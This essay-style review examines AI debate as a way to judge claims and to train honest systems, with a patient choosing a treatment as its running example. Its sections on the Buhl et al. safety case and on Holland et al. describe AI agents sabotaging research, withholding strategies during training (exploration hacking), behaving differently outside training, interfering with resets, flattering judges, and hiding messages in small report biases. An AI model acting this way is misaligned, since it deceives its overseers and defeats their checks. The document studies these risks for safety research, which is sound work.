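### What an even credence rests on

Kovařík's first story begins with a belief that he would not act on. One possible reason for such reluctance is a low credence, and another is a credence that more evidence could easily change. Suppose two patients each have a credence of 0.5 that the drugs would suit them better. The first knows nothing about the drugs and considers every success rate equally likely. The second has the records of 1,000 similar patients, 500 of whom did better on the drugs. If each then hears about one more similar patient who did better on the drugs, the first patient's credence rises to 0.67 and the second's to 0.5005.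 After ten such reports, their credences would be 0.92 and 0.505.

John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. The second patient's 0.5 has a lot of weight and the first patient's has almost none. This difference wouldn't matter if both had to choose a treatment now, because the expected result depends only on the credence, but it matters if they can wait. The first patient has good reason to hear a debate before she chooses, since it could change her mind and therefore her prospects. The second can stop looking and decide on other grounds, such as cost. "A belief I would not act on" makes most sense as a belief like the first patient's, which its holder would rather test before acting on it.

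Scoring rules don't measure this. Suppose the first patient hears a debate in which both specialists go through the 1,000 records. She starts and ends at 0.5, so her Brier score doesn't improve. But she now knows that the question is close for people like her, and that another hour of the same kind of argument is unlikely to change that. To record this gain, we would have to score her on a different question, such as whether the success rate lies between 45% and 55%.

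A credence can also be fragile despite a lot of evidence. In the odd-or-even question, the judge who expected the conditions to fail was 99% sure of the wrong answer after hearing four of the five, and the last one made her switch answers. So a judge can be highly confident at the end of a debate without a settled basis for her confidence. A judge can usefully ask what she would need to hear to change her mind, and how likely it is that someone could have said it.

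### Changes of mind that someone could have predicted

Scores require the right answer, which the patient lacks, but one test of how people update works without it. If a Bayesian could tell today that she would be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident already. Her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the example of the free test, the patient expects a credence of 0.77 with probability 0.47 and 0.17 with probability 0.53. The weighted average is 0.45, her starting credence. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

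To apply the test, an experimenter collects many changes in belief and checks whether the judges' prior beliefs predict them. Suppose that judges who start at 0.7 end on average at 0.8, and that those who start at 0.3 end at 0.2. Their debates are pushing them further in the direction they already leaned, which is confirmation bias. The experimenter can detect this without knowing any of the correct answers. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* (He et al., 2025) measured the bias this way in language models, using a simple regression to predict how much a model's belief would change as it reasoned. Models with more of the bias did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers, so the test seems to detect something that affects accuracy.

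The fault may lie with the debaters instead of the judge. The same study found that when a user had expressed support for a false answer that was easy to justify, models reasoned worse and were less likely to mention considerations against it. Debaters who had learned to win over a particular judge might flatter her opinions in the same way, and her updates would then follow her prior even if she weighed every argument fairly.

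Passing the test proves little. A judge who ignores every debate passes, since her credence never changes. A judge who raises or lowers her credence by 0.2 on a coin toss also passes, although doing so adds 0.04 to her expected Brier score.

A predictable change in judges' beliefs can also occur when nothing is wrong with the debate. If judges start out 90% confident in claims that are true only 60% of the time, a good debate should lower their confidence, and anyone who knew their record could predict this. The debate is then correcting a bias in their prior. The direction of the predictable change helps to tell the cases apart. Movement away from 50% suggests that people are entrenching their opinions, while movement towards it often means that they were overconfident to begin with.

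An audience needs even more care, because its members all hear the same arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of attendees at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, but nobody was there to argue the opposite case. Before and after the event, attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if its development went largely unimpeded.

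Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates. People's earlier estimates did not significantly predict who changed their answers, so there is no clear sign of entrenchment, but familiarity with the subject did. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them.

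It is reasonable for newcomers to move further, since their credences carry little weight. It isn't necessarily suspicious that they all moved the same way, because one strong argument would have that effect on 15 sensible people who heard it together. Since they were all in one room, their responses are closer to one observation than to 15, and the martingale test would need many such events. It would be worrying if newcomers' credences rose by about 12 points whenever the speaker was known in advance to argue for high risk, because they would be failing to allow for information available before the event.

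Kestin and Soares also found that people's confidence in their estimates tended to rise with the estimates, which they take as further evidence that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. They may be right, but people who had merely been persuaded would presumably feel surer too. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher risks after the talk.

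### Scoring a debate by its audience's swing

Some public debates are decided by how far the audience's opinion moves. Like the improvement standard, this method starts from the audience's prior, but it measures persuasion rather than accuracy. Under a proper scoring rule, a judge who raises the probability she gives a claim from 0.5 to 0.9 gains if the claim is true and loses if it is false. Scoring by swing credits the side she moved towards in both cases.

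In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The organisers' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a swing of −3% and a win for the side opposing the motion.

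Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start of the debate, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people replied. The first figure for support after the debate was 61%, which the organisers later revised to 64%. The winning side therefore had the support of about a third of the voters, slightly more than before, in a poll that may have missed many of the people in the hall.

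In a notice that month, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing can't show how many people did. If the same 100 people voted both times, the totals would be the same whether just three supporters switched sides or 36 supporters and all 33 opponents did. In the second case, 69 people would have changed their minds. Because 92% had said they were open to persuasion, it would be interesting to know how many switched, but only matched votes, such as those from Harvard, can show this.

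Swings also favour whichever side starts behind, because it has more people to win over. If one voter in ten on each side had switched for no reason, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, finishing at 63.6%, which rounds to the 64% the organisers reported. The result is what one would expect if LeCun and Mitchell had been no more persuasive than their opponents.

Even a large, well-measured swing in opinion would be weak evidence of which side had the better case, because what moves people depends on what they have already heard. Von Wendt thought that Bengio and Tegmark had much the stronger arguments. One reader who replied to him thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, yet had moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things he already knew and agreed with. His reasoning was sound, since he had already taken their arguments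 into account and Bengio's were new to him. But a poll would have counted his shift as a success for Bengio and Tegmark, the side he found weaker.

Nobody can yet say whether the audience ended up closer to the truth. The drop from 67% to 64% moved it slightly further away if AI development poses an existential threat, and slightly closer if it doesn't. The Harvard audience moved the other way on a similar question. If the target is instead the credence that all the available evidence would justify, and that credence is around 0.6, both audiences may have improved, although a share of votes is only a rough measure of credence.

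## The view that honesty must be the debaters' best strategy

A patient could benefit from debate without hearing one. She could ask an AI system trained to answer medical questions by debating thousands of other cases before other judges. She would trust its answer because the system had lost too many debates by lying in training to learn to lie. On this view, rewarding debaters for honesty matters more than getting any single verdict right.

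Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training method, whereas Kovařík and Carey describe their proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable systems. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) similarly distinguish a training method that makes honesty a model's best policy from a mechanism that catches false statements while the model is in use.

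Training can work even if the judge makes many random mistakes. If judges pick the honest debater 60% of the time, and the winner of each debate gains a point while the loser loses one, the honest debater gains 0.2 points per debate on average. Over 1,000 debates, the honest side should win about 600, and the chance that it wins fewer than half is below one in a billion, so training would reliably favor honesty. But a patient who followed the verdict of just one of those debates would have a 40% chance of getting the wrong treatment.

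Judges' systematic mistakes are worse for training than their random ones. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time but always believe a debater who cites a very recent study. A patient watching one debate might face only a 5% risk of a wrong verdict. A system in training would learn to cite such studies more often because doing so wins, and the judges' error rate would rise above 5%. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore expect judges' random errors to average out over training and worry only about the systematic ones.

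### How the judge awards the win

Abram Demski argued in 2020 that having the judge vote for whichever side seems more likely to be right is a poor way to train debaters. In his example, people who can add only two numbers at a time want an AI system to add long lists.

Alice and Bob are debating the sum of the list 12, 9, 15, 14, 8, 11, 10, 12, which is 91. Alice says it is 92. Bob says it is 91, because the first four numbers make 50 and the last four make 41. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but she can't tell whether either half is right. If she votes according to her real belief, Bob gains almost nothing by explaining himself, since he has added two claims that she can't check and that Alice can attack. Early in training, when both systems often say false things, the judge has no reason to trust either, so they get no reward for breaking the problem down and may never learn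 to do it.

Late in training, the judge may trust the first debater too much. If the systems have become honest and Alice answers first, she will usually have taken the best answer. The judge comes to expect this and discounts Bob's objections as what a player says when the true answer has already been taken. Even if Bob catches Alice in a false statement, it might be a slip that doesn't affect her total. Alice could then start lying at little risk, so an honest vote fails to keep the debaters honest even after they have become honest.

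A stricter rule solves the problem in this example. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, pointed Demski to the rules that OpenAI was using in its debate experiments at the end of 2019. Under those rules, when the debaters disagree about part of a claim, they debate that part, and the judge decides the whole debate on the result. Alice must now say which of Bob's two totals is wrong. She says the first four numbers make 51. Bob splits them into two pairs and says they make 21 and 29. Alice says the second pair makes 30. The judge adds that pair, 15 and 14, and gets 29, so Bob wins.

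The judge has rewarded the right debater, but her verdict isn't a belief about the total. She has added one pair of numbers from the list and hasn't looked at the other six. Bob's win is a reason to believe the total is 91 only if Alice would have attacked any false figure she saw. Christiano relied on the same assumption in his general instruction that a judge with N steps of debate left should treat every unchallenged claim as one its author could defend in an N-step debate. He accepted that this assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end, he said, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by making one.

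Demski also considered two simpler rules and rejected both. Under the first rule, the judge counts every unanswered statement as true, so the debaters will fight for the last word. Under the second rule, the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, and otherwise the judge votes according to her own belief. The debaters are then safest saying very little, so Alice can announce 92 and decline to elaborate.

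Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, defended the honest vote. She suggested training the systems on human debates first, so that the judge has something worth rewarding from the start. In her version, each debater also argues an assigned side of a yes-or-no question, so the judge can't guess who is honest from who spoke first. Demski said this greatly reduced his worry. But one debater must now always defend the false answer, so they can no longer both settle on telling the truth. Success now depends on whether the judge usually recognizes the false answer.

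For someone with a single decision to make, the honest vote has a clear advantage because it at least expresses what she believes. A patient who judges by a strict rule instead knows who won, but she still has to find out how often winners under that rule are right. Her specialists may also never have trained under the rule, and they might leave a false claim unchallenged out of politeness.

### A safety case built on debate

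Buhl and colleagues give the most detailed account of how debate training could justify relying on a system. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they say the argument is not strong with current techniques. The sketch is useful because it shows what someone would have to establish to make the argument.

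The system in the sketch is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and in that time it might do one to two weeks of human work. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the staff reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues define honesty here as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the system as a lie does.

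Their argument begins with the claim that training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as anyone could. To support it, they would need a proof that good enough players exist within realistic limits on computing power, and signs that further training brings little improvement. The hardest part is ruling out exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. A debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. One possible test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues have several such ideas but say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

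The next claim is that a system playing this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′. Since people can't check the answers directly, the argument relies on an imaginary procedure, M, which works out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess each line of debate. Running M would take far too much computation. A real debate follows only one line, and Buhl and colleagues compare it to a single game of Go between strong players, which is evidence about which moves were best. They need to show that the trained system's answers match M's, allowing for small disturbances, and that M's answers are mostly true.

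Either could fail. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find, would make the debate and M disagree. M itself could be wrong if a debater used a word in different senses in different branches, because a judge who sees only the ends of the branches wouldn't notice. Some truths may also be hard to argue for step by step. For example, an experienced researcher often knows which project is promising without being able to prove it. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgements to be among the most challenging parts of the case.

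The system must then stay as accurate in use as it was in training. It might behave well only while it believes it is in training, or it might meet questions unlike any it has seen. The proposed solution is to keep training the system while it is in use. The developers use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and retrain the system on the results at regular intervals. If its behaviour changes, the developers expect the next round of training to correct it before the error rate passes a second, slightly higher limit, ε.

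The last claim is that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as though the system had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. They argue that effective sabotage would take at least some number, Z, of bad actions in one working period, and that the system is very unlikely to get that many past the debates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system takes 1,000 actions in a period, one in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

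That calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. A system that behaved perfectly in nine periods and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same error rate, but would succeed once in every ten periods. This is one reason to reset the data centre, since a reset makes it harder for the system to coordinate its errors across periods. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they are alike. Another safeguard is to debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time, but this helps less if the same weakness in the judges affects every debate.

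### Settings that tolerate errors

Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's formal version of the condition that a few errors do little damage. Let ρ be the most damage any one decision can do, compared with the best decision, and let k be the number of decisions before the next retraining. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If one bad decision costs at most £1,000 and the system makes 50 decisions between rounds of retraining, a sudden change in its behaviour can cost at most £50,000 before anyone corrects it.

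Over T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is then at most roughly proportional to

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term, the cost of learning, shrinks as the system makes more decisions. The second term never shrinks, because it comes from the errors that debate training leaves in place. If ρ is £1,000 and the error rate ε′ is one in 1,000, the second term is £1 per decision, which a company might be happy to accept.

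A patient choosing an operation can't spread the loss in this way. If the wrong choice could kill her, ρ is her life, and retraining the system afterwards may help other patients but not her. An error rate of one in 1,000 may still be far lower than her specialists', in which case she would be right to prefer the system. But the safety case doesn't show whether the system's errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on cases like hers. It also excludes questions that involve value judgements, and choosing between treatments usually involves some.

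Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In a high-stakes setting, by definition, a few errors can do unacceptable harm. The claim that the system will stay accurate in use also fails, because developers can't wait for a disaster and then retrain it. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the system takes any of them, which would restore some of the protection. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about the most serious matters, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be harmless, but nobody has shown this.

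More immediately, they hope that some important work, including early research on making later systems safe, is low-stakes if people take enough care over the setting. Other critics object to the approach itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety engineers in other industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism only partly applies to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, because their argument depends on how developers train the system and on whether they continue training it during use.

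So far, experiments on debate as a source of training rewards support it only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a judge rewarded correct answers to coding and logic problems more reliably when one model proposed answers and another criticised them. The judge did so only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from a better-informed second opinion. That may be enough to improve training on such problems, but it is little evidence that a liar struggles to answer objections, as the 2018 proposal assumes.

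### Measuring how far honesty pays

Most debate experiments report how often the judge reaches the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for training. They imagine a protocol in which an AI picks whichever answer it likes and the judge believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The judge in their protocol would therefore be more than 90% accurate, but the model would be rewarded just as much for lying.

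Their own measure, the agent score difference, compares two runs on the same question. In one, the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability p₁. In the other, the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability p₂. The agent score difference is then

log p₁ − log p₂.

If a truthful AI convinces the judge to 0.8 and a lying one convinces her to 0.6, the difference is 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because the judge hears different arguments in each run. The credulous judge gives 1 in both, so her difference is 0. (In a debate where both sides speak at once and are equally able, the transcript is the same whichever debater one calls the AI, and so the measure depends only on how accurate the judge is.)

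Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also model how a system might respond to these rewards. In one version, it argues for the true answer with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), which is 57% in the example. A system that pursued reward more single-mindedly would argue for the true answer nearly every time, because even a slightly higher reward makes it the better choice, and would lie just as reliably if lying were rewarded more.

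They tried the measure on 100 school maths problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the debaters were stronger models from 2024, some with a calculator. For these results they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which makes the difference twice the gap between p₁ and p₂, so it can range from −2 to 2.

| What the judge hears | Agent score difference | Average gap between p₁ and p₂ |
|---|---|---|
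| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Nothing (the AI scores by agreeing with her) | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument from one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| A consultant whom she can question | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate rewarded honesty most strongly, but a judge who heard no arguments rewarded it almost as much, presumably because she could solve many of the problems herself. The poor result for consultancy is more striking, since questioning a lone adviser seems to have made this judge easier to mislead than hearing a single argument did. Among the debates, neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters spoke at the same time made a significant difference. More persuasive debaters also gave honesty a larger advantage, which is encouraging for stronger systems, although a trend across five debater set-ups and one weak judge is only limited evidence.

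The experiment also measured only how much reward lying would bring. The models argued for false answers because they were instructed to, and a system that had learned to lie for its own ends might lie better.

A more basic problem with averages is that they can hide the questions on which lying wins. Suppose honesty wins on 95 questions out of 100 and lying wins on the other five. The average strongly favours honesty, but a system that can recognise the five will learn to lie on them and be honest on the rest. Winning on average makes honesty the best strategy only for a system that can't tell the questions apart, and the systems that people most want to supervise can probably tell more of them apart than their judges can. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend also looking at a protocol's worst scores, since even one rare failure by a very capable system could be catastrophic.

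### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models argue better for what they believe. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then asked the questions again in different words and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

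In some debates, models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a fictional judge, whom the researchers had designed to disagree with them. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but they rarely switched without the description. If a patient's specialists behaved this way, they would argue for whatever she already seemed to want.

Each side had three turns per debate, and every model debated every other. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the character that the debaters had read about. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, o3 scored 111 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88, so o3 would be expected to win about 76% of debates between them.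 Carro and colleagues then rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its belief and those in which it argued against that belief. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their beliefs.

Next, they had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments on the same question, one for and one against the belief of the model that wrote both, without saying which was which. It preferred the arguments against the model's belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence, and preferences this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. When asked which argument was less aggressive, it picked the one against the model's belief 46% of the time, so models were slightly more combative when they argued against their own beliefs.

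The models thus won more often when they argued for what they believed, but another judge considered their arguments for the opposite view better. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it seems to in people, though they doubt that this carries over to AI systems. They take the win rates to support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

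A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters before they started. The judge decided each question 24 times in simultaneous debates, with different debaters on each side, and chose the same answer 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues think that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. Most models would also agree on many of the questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. If the debaters and the judge share most of their opinions, the judge will usually already favour the side that a debater believes, and that side can win with the weaker argument. Training on such verdicts would teach systems to agree with their judges, whether or not the systems were being honest.

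The order of speaking mattered too. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half the debates in five of the six pairings, so training on those debates would partly reward going last. Simultaneous turns avoid that problem, but the judge's opinions can still affect the verdict. All the judges were language models, and without right answers to check their verdicts against, the experiment can't show whether debate moved them towards the truth. It does show that "the debater who believes its own case wins" and "the better argument wins" are not always both true.

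### Correct verdicts in unsafe debates

Even debaters who never say anything false can choose which truths to tell. Holland, Zhu and Xue argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a guarantee about the verdict doesn't make the whole exchange safe. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and does so with accurate evidence, but it chooses that evidence to also persuade the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict is right and every statement is true, yet the debater has influenced the judge's opinion on a question the debate wasn't supposed to be about, without making it harder to win.

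Similarly, a specialist could use only accurate studies to prove that the drugs are better for a patient, but pick the ones that make surgeons look reckless. The patient would be right to take the drugs, but a year later she might refuse an operation she needs because those studies made her distrust surgeons.

Buhl and colleagues noticed a related gap in their own scheme, which is that debates about whether a research paper contains false claims could miss statements that are true but misleading. They hope that debating each step of the agent's work will catch some of these.

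Holland and colleagues call this behaviour task-admissible latent optimisation, which means pursuing a hidden aim while still doing the assigned task well enough. To measure it, they use a version of the doubly-efficient debate described earlier. Alice takes the judge through a long computation that involves chance. At each step she reports the probability that the next binary digit is 1, and a random draw with that probability sets the digit. If Bob thinks a report is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge then tests the report by sampling and decides who wins. Small inaccuracies are unavoidable, so the judge has to allow some.

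Alice uses that allowance to send a message about a hidden fact that has nothing to do with the question. She raises every report by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers every report by Δ if it is false. The judge tolerates any single report that is off by less than 1/(4d), where d is at least 150 and depends on how sensitive the computation is to small errors. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d) and both debaters take enough samples, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what an exact computation would give. Each report reveals very little about the hidden fact, but over T steps the information in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to know about the fact.

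This proves that a substantial leak can occur even when the reports are accurate and the verdict is correct, but the leak may be slow. If d is 150, Alice must keep Δ below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. A long AI computation might take that many steps, but an hour of conversation wouldn't. The theorem also covers less than the bridge example suggests. It measures how much the judge could learn about a hidden fact, which is harmful only if the fact should have stayed secret or if someone uses it to steer her. Holland and colleagues mention measuring the distortion of her beliefs instead, but their theorems don't cover this.

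They propose a partial remedy, which lets Bob complain that Alice's reports have drifted in one direction over the last W steps, even if each report is acceptable by itself. This works because random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, while a constant push adds up. Under this rule, an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, whereas one who shifts her reports by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most once in 150 debates. With W at 10,000 and d at 150, shifts of 1/15,000 or more become a losing strategy, and an Alice who stayed just below that would need about 225 million steps to reach the same level of disclosure. But the judge may have to recheck 10,000 steps. The remedy also requires a correct probability to compare each report with. No such figure exists for which true studies a specialist ought to mention, so Bob would have nothing to compare the specialist's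 selection with.

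## The view that the stakes set how sure one must be

A patient who is 90% sure that a week of tablets will help her should probably take them. If she is equally sure that she needs an operation that could kill her, she may do better to wait. On this view, how sure a judge must be before acting on a debate's verdict depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so the reliability a debate needs varies with the decision.

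### The action threshold

Suppose a debate comes out in favour of the operation. The patient can have it, or she can hold back and take the drugs. Let p be her credence that the operation is better for her. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, which here means having the operation when the drugs were better, and let H be the cost of wrongly holding back. Her expected cost is (1 − p)W if she has the operation and pH if she doesn't. Acting is therefore the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)W, which is the same as

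p > W / (W + H).

The right-hand side is her action threshold. If an unnecessary operation would be 99 times as bad as putting off a necessary one, the threshold is 99%. If it would be 4 times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and if the two mistakes would be equally bad, it is 50%.

High stakes alone are no reason to demand more certainty, because only the ratio of the harms from the two possible errors matters. The legal economist Louis Kaplow notes in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that serious crimes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions. If both become worse by the same factor, the threshold for conviction stays the same. Similarly, a patient may die from an operation but be just as likely to die without it if she needs it. Her stakes are enormous, but her threshold for having the operation is about 50%.

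The threshold can also be far below 50%. If a needless course of antibiotics would do a patient 1 unit of harm and an untreated infection would do her 19, she should take the antibiotics once she is more than 5% sure she has the infection. At 10%, for example, she would be right to act on the claim that she is infected even though she believes it is probably false.

The same reasoning shows when a debate doesn't affect what someone should do. A patient who needs to be 99% sure before having the operation should choose the drugs as long as she is more than 1% sure that they are better. If a debate raises her confidence in the drugs from 45% to 95%, she should still make the same choice.

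### What one verdict is worth

To compare a verdict with the threshold, the patient has to work out how much the verdict should change her confidence. She can treat the debate like a medical test and ask how often it favours a claim when the claim is true, and how often when it is false. The first rate divided by the second is the verdict's likelihood ratio. If debates like hers reach the right answer 90% of the time whichever treatment is better, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

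Her odds after the debate equal her prior odds times this ratio. If she starts at 50%, her odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, so her credence in the operation should be 90%. That passes a threshold of 80% but falls well short of 99%. She may be overconfident and feel surer than 90%, but that doesn't make the debate more reliable.

If she starts out 1% confident that she needs the operation, the same verdict should raise her confidence only to about 8%. Of 1,000 patients like her, ten need the operation, and the verdict is for operating on nine of them. The verdict is also for operating on 99 of the 990 who don't need it. So only nine of the 108 patients with that verdict need the operation.

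Kaplow uses similar arithmetic to show how much a court's conclusion depends on which cases come before it. Suppose harmful acts produce a certain kind of evidence 10% of the time and harmless acts produce it 5% of the time. If the court sees 100 cases of each, two-thirds of the defendants with such evidence against them acted harmfully. If it sees only 20 harmful acts for every 100 harmless ones, the figure falls to two-sevenths. Likewise, the right starting point for judging a debated claim is the share of debated claims that are true. If doctors refer only difficult cases to a debate, figures for all patients are the wrong starting point.

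The table shows how accurate a debate must be, on either side of the question, for one favourable verdict to raise the judge's confidence to her threshold.

| Credence before the debate | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 80% | Threshold of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| 20% | 80% | 94% | 99.75% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 80% | Already past it | 50% | 96% |

A debate can also be more reliable in one direction than in the other. Suppose the case for the operation is easier to make vivid, so that debates favour the operation 95% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it isn't. A verdict for the operation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, which raises a patient's credence in the operation from 50% to 66%. A verdict for the drugs has a ratio of 10, which raises her credence in the drugs from 50% to 91%. An overall accuracy figure would not show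 this difference. Doctors are used to reading test results this way, but Kaplow (2024) observes that legal scholars have given likelihood ratios only modest attention, mainly in connection with scientific evidence such as DNA tests.

### Several debates on the same question

A patient who reaches 90% after one debate could ask for more debates. If the debates are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two verdicts for the operation give odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%, just short of the 99% needed. Three give 729 to 1, or 99.86%, which is enough. A patient who started at 1% would need five. A debate that goes the other way cancels one in favour.

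Independence means that, given the true answer, a mistake in one debate doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. But three debates may all rely on the same flawed trial of the operation. If that flaw determines the verdict, the second and third debates will repeat the first verdict whether it is right or wrong. The combined ratio then stays at 9, and the patient should stay 90% sure even though three panels agree.

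Real debates probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes every debate on a question come out wrong, and unrelated mistakes bring each debate's total error rate to 10%. Three verdicts for the operation then have a combined ratio of about 16, which raises the patient's confidence from 50% to 94%. Even if she held a hundred debates and went with the majority, she would be right only about 95% of the time. Past that point, she would gain more from a debate with different experts, different studies and a different judge.

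### Standards of proof

Courts have long had to act on disputed claims, and many lawyers interpret their standards of proof as probability thresholds. In American civil cases, the plaintiff must usually show that the claim is more likely than not, which suggests a threshold of 50%. Federal judges in a survey cited by Kaplow put the stricter "clear and convincing" standard at 75% on average. Some people loosely associate proof beyond reasonable doubt with 95%, although many commentators refuse to put a number on it.

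The law professor John Kaplan derived such thresholds from costs in 1968. His rule, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets it out, is to convict when

P > 1 / (1 + D₉/Dᵢ),

where P is the probability of guilt, D₉ is the cost of acquitting a guilty person and Dᵢ is the cost of convicting an innocent one. This is the patient's rule in different symbols. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as lawyers usually assume in a civil case, it is 50%.

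The MIT OpenCourseWare notes suggest a reason for treating criminal and civil cases differently. A criminal court can decline to punish anyone, but after an accident someone has to bear the loss, and a court that refuses compensation leaves it with the victim. The patient's position is closer to the civil court's, because she will live with the consequences whether she acts or holds back.

Kaplan also thought that the right threshold should vary with the crime and even with the defendant, which leads to awkward results. A defendant's criminal record could affect how bad it would be to wrongly free him, yet Kaplan approved of keeping such records from jurors in case they convicted an innocent man. More generally, a rule that looks best for one case may work badly when a court applies it to thousands. *Decision theory and standards of proof* describes a dispute between Kaplan and Laurence Tribe,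 another law professor, over whether mathematical methods belong in jury verdicts, and reports the opposing view that mathematical precision is incompatible with some of the values a legal system embodies. A patient has less reason to worry about this because she can set her threshold privately, whereas a court would be announcing how many innocent people it is prepared to see punished.

Another problem is that a debate compares only the answers that the debaters defend. Cheng (2013) argues in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* that the civil standard should be a ratio of probabilities instead of a fixed threshold of 50%. That suits a contest between two stories. But suppose a patient has a 40% chance of doing best with the drugs, 10% with the operation and 50% with no treatment. The drugs should easily win a debate against the operation, even though no treatment is the best choice.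 A 4-to-1 win therefore justifies acting only if the debate left out no better answer.

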